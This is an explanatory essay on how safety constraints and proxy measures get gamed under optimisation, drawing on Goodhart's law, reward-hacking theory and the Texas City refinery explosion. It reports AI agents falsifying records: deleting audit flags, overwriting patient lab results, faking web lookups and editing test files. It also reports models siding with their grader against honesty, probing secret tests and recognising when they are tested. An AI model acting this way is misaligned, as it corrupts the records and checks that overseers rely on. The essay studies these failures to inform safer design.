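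Software agents can also alter the records. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 40 tasks in which an agent could hit a target by breaking a rule. Some agents deleted audit flags, and some created dummy files to pass a check that a file existed. In one task, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. MiniMax-M2.7 treated the other 25 lab results as probable data entry errors and overwrote them with values that passed.

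The best-documented example of a faked check comes from ordinary use of ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. An OpenAI post quoted by the forum user Jayjader attributes this to a training bug that accidentally rewarded superficial use of the web tool. Deliberately rewarding an agent for making lookups, without testing whether they affected its decisions, could create the same problem.

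Refusing to act is a borderline case of gaming. A car that never merges has few breaches and probably few crashes, so its low count is not misleading. Refusing to merge becomes gaming if it moves the harm elsewhere, for instance if other drivers run into the car after it stops at the end of the slip road. Osei's penalty has the same weakness, because a robot that ignores the dirt altogether incurs no penalty.

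Five of the seven cases increase harm without warning, so a designer who studies only breaches cannot detect them, no matter how many breaches are recorded.

### Goodhart's law and a ceiling

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. A ceiling seems less prone to this problem than a quantity to maximise, because the agent gains nothing by going further below the ceiling.

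That is true only while the agent is well within its budget. When the policy exceeds the budget, a standard constrained learner raises the multiplier λ, and each unit of cost removed is worth λ points of reward. The learner then has the same incentive as one that must minimise breaches. Once the cost stays below the budget, λ falls towards zero and the incentive disappears.

Training also favors whichever way of getting under the ceiling loses the least reward. Suppose a car must eliminate 100 breaches. If leaving more room would lose 5 points of reward and tailgating at matched speed would lose only 1, the car will learn to tailgate. The ceiling limits the amount of gaming, but gaming may account for all of the required improvement.

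*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail. One of them, regressional failure, occurs because any imperfect measure is partly noise. Suppose half the variation in breach counts between policies comes from real differences in danger and half from unrelated factors. A policy with 60% fewer breaches than average will then typically be only 30% less dangerous than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind of failure to correct, since a designer who knows the size of the noise can allow for it.

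A ceiling does not prevent this error, which Manheim and Garrabrant model with a threshold that the measure has to pass. A constrained learner faces a similar problem with its own estimates. If it underestimates the constrained quantity for a policy, that policy will seem to stay within the limit. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, identify such underestimates as a key reason why constrained learners exceed their limits during training.

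Extremal failure occurs when optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. A conversion rate measured at 1,000 breaches per million kilometres may still be about right at 900 but badly wrong at 10, where most of the remaining breaches might come from sensor faults. A loose ceiling may never push the car that far. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If they do so often enough, pushing the measure further does harm, and otherwise it may merely be useless. These results concern a measure under ever stronger optimisation, so they apply more to a designer who keeps tightening a budget than to one who sets it once.

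In the causal kind of gaming, the agent changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. A car with a budget for hard braking can brake less, even when it should brake. A ceiling offers little protection here, because even the first small improvement in the measure may not advance the goal.

Manheim and Garrabrant's last kind, adversarial failure, involves someone with different goals. Their example is a possibly untrue story about colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the reward. The designer of a learning agent creates the motive to game a measure by making the agent's reward depend on it. When the measure has a ceiling, that motive is strong only if the ceiling interferes with the task.

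### When fewer breaches can mean more harm

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true goal "hackable" if the proxy ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true goal. A margin is hackable in this sense if one policy has fewer breaches than another but causes more harm.

It is easy to construct a pair of policies in which the one with fewer breaches causes more harm. Suppose policies A and B each average 10 breaches per run, but A averages 2 harms and B averages 1. A third policy stays parked and has no breaches or harms. An agent that follows A in 99 runs out of 100 and stays parked in the other averages 9.9 breaches and 1.98 harms per run, which is fewer breaches than B but almost twice the harm.

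Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. If an agent can randomize its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true goal does, or if either the proxy or the true goal scores all policies equally. The same limit applies among policies that score well on the proxy. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for a finite list of policies, provided the policies differ enough in what they do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition to the original theorem.

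Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms, each either cleaned or not. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, a worse result never gets a higher reward than a better one, because the omitted kitchen is worth no more than either counted room. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot gets a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. Omitting rooms is safe in this example when they are worth no more in total than the least important room counted.

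A ceiling is safe if every policy within the margin budget keeps harm below an acceptable level, even if the margin ranks some of those policies wrongly. In the earlier example, the merging car's budget of 0.1 seconds met this condition, but only for an acceptable level of one collision in ten merges. The theorem does not rule out a safe ceiling, because it shows that some policies will have fewer breaches and more harm, but not whether any of them would exceed the acceptable level. However, a budget loose enough to be practical keeps collisions rare only if the conversion rate stays low.

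It also does not show that training will find such a policy. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They list constrained reinforcement learning among the possible alternatives to maximising a reward, but they do not prove that a constraint on a proxy is safe.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) use a less strict definition of hackability, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. A proxy that correlates with the true goal is hackable if the best policy for the proxy does worse on the true goal than a chosen reference policy. For a car, the reference could be its policy before training. This definition may be closer to what an engineer cares about, but it would not count the proxy as hackable if the trained car cut its breaches by 90% and still crashed as often as before.

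### Experiments on models that follow the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training teaches a language model to please whatever scores its work. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training and further trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

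In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The researchers also used documents about harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or the law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

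Training that rewards cheating seems to have a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On one question of style, the grader's documents shifted this version's behaviour by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

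The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. None of these models was learning to keep a safety cost within a budget, and the results do not show how a conversion rate would change. But constrained training also uses a grader to measure the cost, such as a program that counts breaches, so the same tendency could matter there.

A model's tendency to follow its grader could also help. When the late version of o3 had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early version did. But a model that follows its grader may respect a safety limit very reliably where the monitor works and hardly at all where the monitor misses violations. Its record in monitored situations would then be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

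In other evaluations, models have exploited the measurement itself. METR (2026), which tests models for dangerous abilities, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. The model sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained.

In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 63% for Grok 4.20. Ignorance of the rules does not explain most of these violations. When the researchers asked the models to judge their own runs, seven of the 11 models that committed violations recognised at least 82% of their violations as unethical.

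These percentages should not be applied to safety costs in general, because the researchers designed the tasks to have loopholes and put the agents under pressure to reach a target. The results also depended heavily on the setting. Models manipulated data in 67% of runs when preparing a journal article but in 4.5% when preparing a very similar grant application. The results are most relevant to tight safety limits, which create comparable pressure when an agent cannot complete its task within them.

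### Texas City and the incentive not to report

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). A drum had overfilled, and liquid shot out of its stack before the explosions and fires (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2025).

BP had measured its safety record by injuries to individuals, such as those from slips, falls and vehicle accidents, the board's chairman told reporters (*CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, Oil & Gas Journal). These injuries are frequent enough to count, but they have little to do with whether a drum overfills, so a company can prevent every fall and still have a dangerous plant. BP's measure was like rewarding Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot only for cleaning the attic, except that BP left out the risk of a major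 accident, which matters far more than uncleaned rooms.

The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, used a similar surrogate when it concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports that the investigators linked this focus to the agency's failure to enforce process safety rules at plants like Texas City. The agency had made only one planned process safety inspection there, in 1998, although the refinery had a history of fatal accidents going back to 1985.

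BP's injury count gave no warning of the explosion, but there were other warnings. Claims Journal (2007) quotes the chairman's statement that executives and the board of directors "either did not get, or failed to respond to" audits and information about process risks. Texas City is a case of a bad surrogate rather than proof of deliberate gaming, since nothing in these findings shows that BP reduced minor injuries to hide the larger danger.

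Companies could add near misses to their injury counts, but then they depend on workers to report them. Manheim and Garrabrant quote Campbell's law, which states that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. If a report counts against the person who makes it, that person has an obvious reason to keep quiet. Here is what could follow, with invented figures, if one dangerous event in 1,000 ends in harm:

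| | Dangerous events | Reported | Harms after a reported event | Harms without warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports carry no penalty | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports count against workers | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Reported events fall by 80%, but the conversion rate stays at 1 in 1,000, so even a careful check of that rate would not reveal the problem. The only sign is that more harms occur without a report.

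Texas City offers limited evidence that penalties lead to poor reporting. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP's executives to set up a better system for reporting incidents and to use new safety indicators. That suggests reporting was inadequate, but not that penalties were the cause. The software agents that deleted audit flags are a more direct example, because they removed bad records that stopped them from meeting a target.

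### Adding more measures

When a constraint is known to miss some kind of danger, a designer can add a measure that covers it. A minimum following distance catches a car that tailgates at the same speed as the car ahead, and a minimum gap behind makes it harder for the car to shift danger onto the driver behind it. Each measure should have its own limit, because under a combined limit the car can offset worse tailgating with fewer sharp merges.

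The new measures will have loopholes too, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that multiple measures behave much like one. If all the measures rely on the same log, adding more does little to stop an agent that can edit it. The main drawback is that more limits reject more good policies. If each of ten measures wrongly rejects a safe policy 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one will reject it about 40% of the time. A merging car that must keep many required distances may also find no opening that satisfies them all.

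### Hiding or varying the threshold

The designer could draw a new TTC threshold between 1 and 2 seconds for each run and hide it from the car. An encounter with a lowest TTC of 1.6 seconds would then count as a breach 40% of the time, so the car could no longer stay just above 1.5 seconds without risking a penalty. But on average, this is the same as a fixed penalty schedule that rises steadily as the lowest TTC falls from 2 seconds to 1. The car can avoid the penalty by staying at 2 seconds, which makes merging harder. A car that tailgates at the same speed as the car ahead still passes every threshold.

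An agent trained with a fixed threshold learns it from the penalties, as Hao's robot arm learned where the pillars were. The designer can keep a threshold secret only by reserving it for tests and not training on the results. Even using such a test to choose between versions of the software gradually selects for policies that happen to do well on it.

Language models may also recognise secret tests. Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled 99–100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. However, models do not always guess correctly what a secret test measures. Forkast describes a set of samples in which a model completely misidentified what was being measured about 70% of the time. Secrecy also prevents honest engineers from designing for the limit and outsiders from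 checking whether it is reasonable.

### Keeping a limit on harm

A second constraint, on harm itself, covers every kind of gaming in the table, as long as someone counts all the harm. For a car, that includes crashes it caused between other vehicles. The rarity of crashes is again a difficulty, but this constraint can reveal a large failure much sooner than a small one.

Suppose the margin data predict 0.1 crashes per million kilometres, but because of gaming the true rate is 1. The designer will withdraw the policy if it crashes three times within 5 million kilometres. A policy as safe as predicted would reach three crashes about 1.4% of the time, and the gamed one about 88% of the time. The rule catches a bad policy only after three crashes. If the true rate were 0.2, twice the predicted rate, the rule would catch the policy only about 8% of the time.

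For software agents, designers can look for harm in the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI recommends asking what outcome the sequence is leading towards, as well as whether each action is allowed. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and built new tests from the failures. It reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but gives no figures for this. The drawbacks are that a person or another model has to review entire runs, and that the first tests of this kind exist only because something has already gone wrong.

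### Measuring the conversion rate again

If training can change the conversion rate from breaches to crashes, designers should keep measuring it. Estimating the rate to within about 20% takes 25 crashes, which means 25,000 breaches if 1 in 1,000 leads to a crash. A car with 1,000 breaches per million kilometres must drive 25 million kilometres to reach that number. If breaches fall by 90%, it must drive 250 million, which would take a fleet the size of Waymo's most of a year. Checking a constraint therefore takes longer when it appears to work better, and the software will probably have changed before the check is finished.

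This is easier with software agents, because a guard program can test afterwards whether each skipped check would have failed. Regular checking can expose falsely reassuring estimates. Williams and colleagues replayed old conversations with GPT-5.4 to predict how often it would misbehave in 20 ways, then compared the predictions with real use. They updated their method after OpenAI had released the model, but fixed the predictions before looking at the real rates. They predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the test environment and the real one.

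The main drawback of this remedy is that the check came after people had used the model. The check can also miss the worst failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a sample of 1 million conversations will probably not include a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million. The chance that it does is about 10%.

A designer can use new evidence to correct the cost function as well as monitor it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the corrected reward does at least as well on the true goal as the reference policy. But this requires feedback from someone who can recognise the true goal, and a person watching a car tailgate for an hour without crashing may see nothing to correct.
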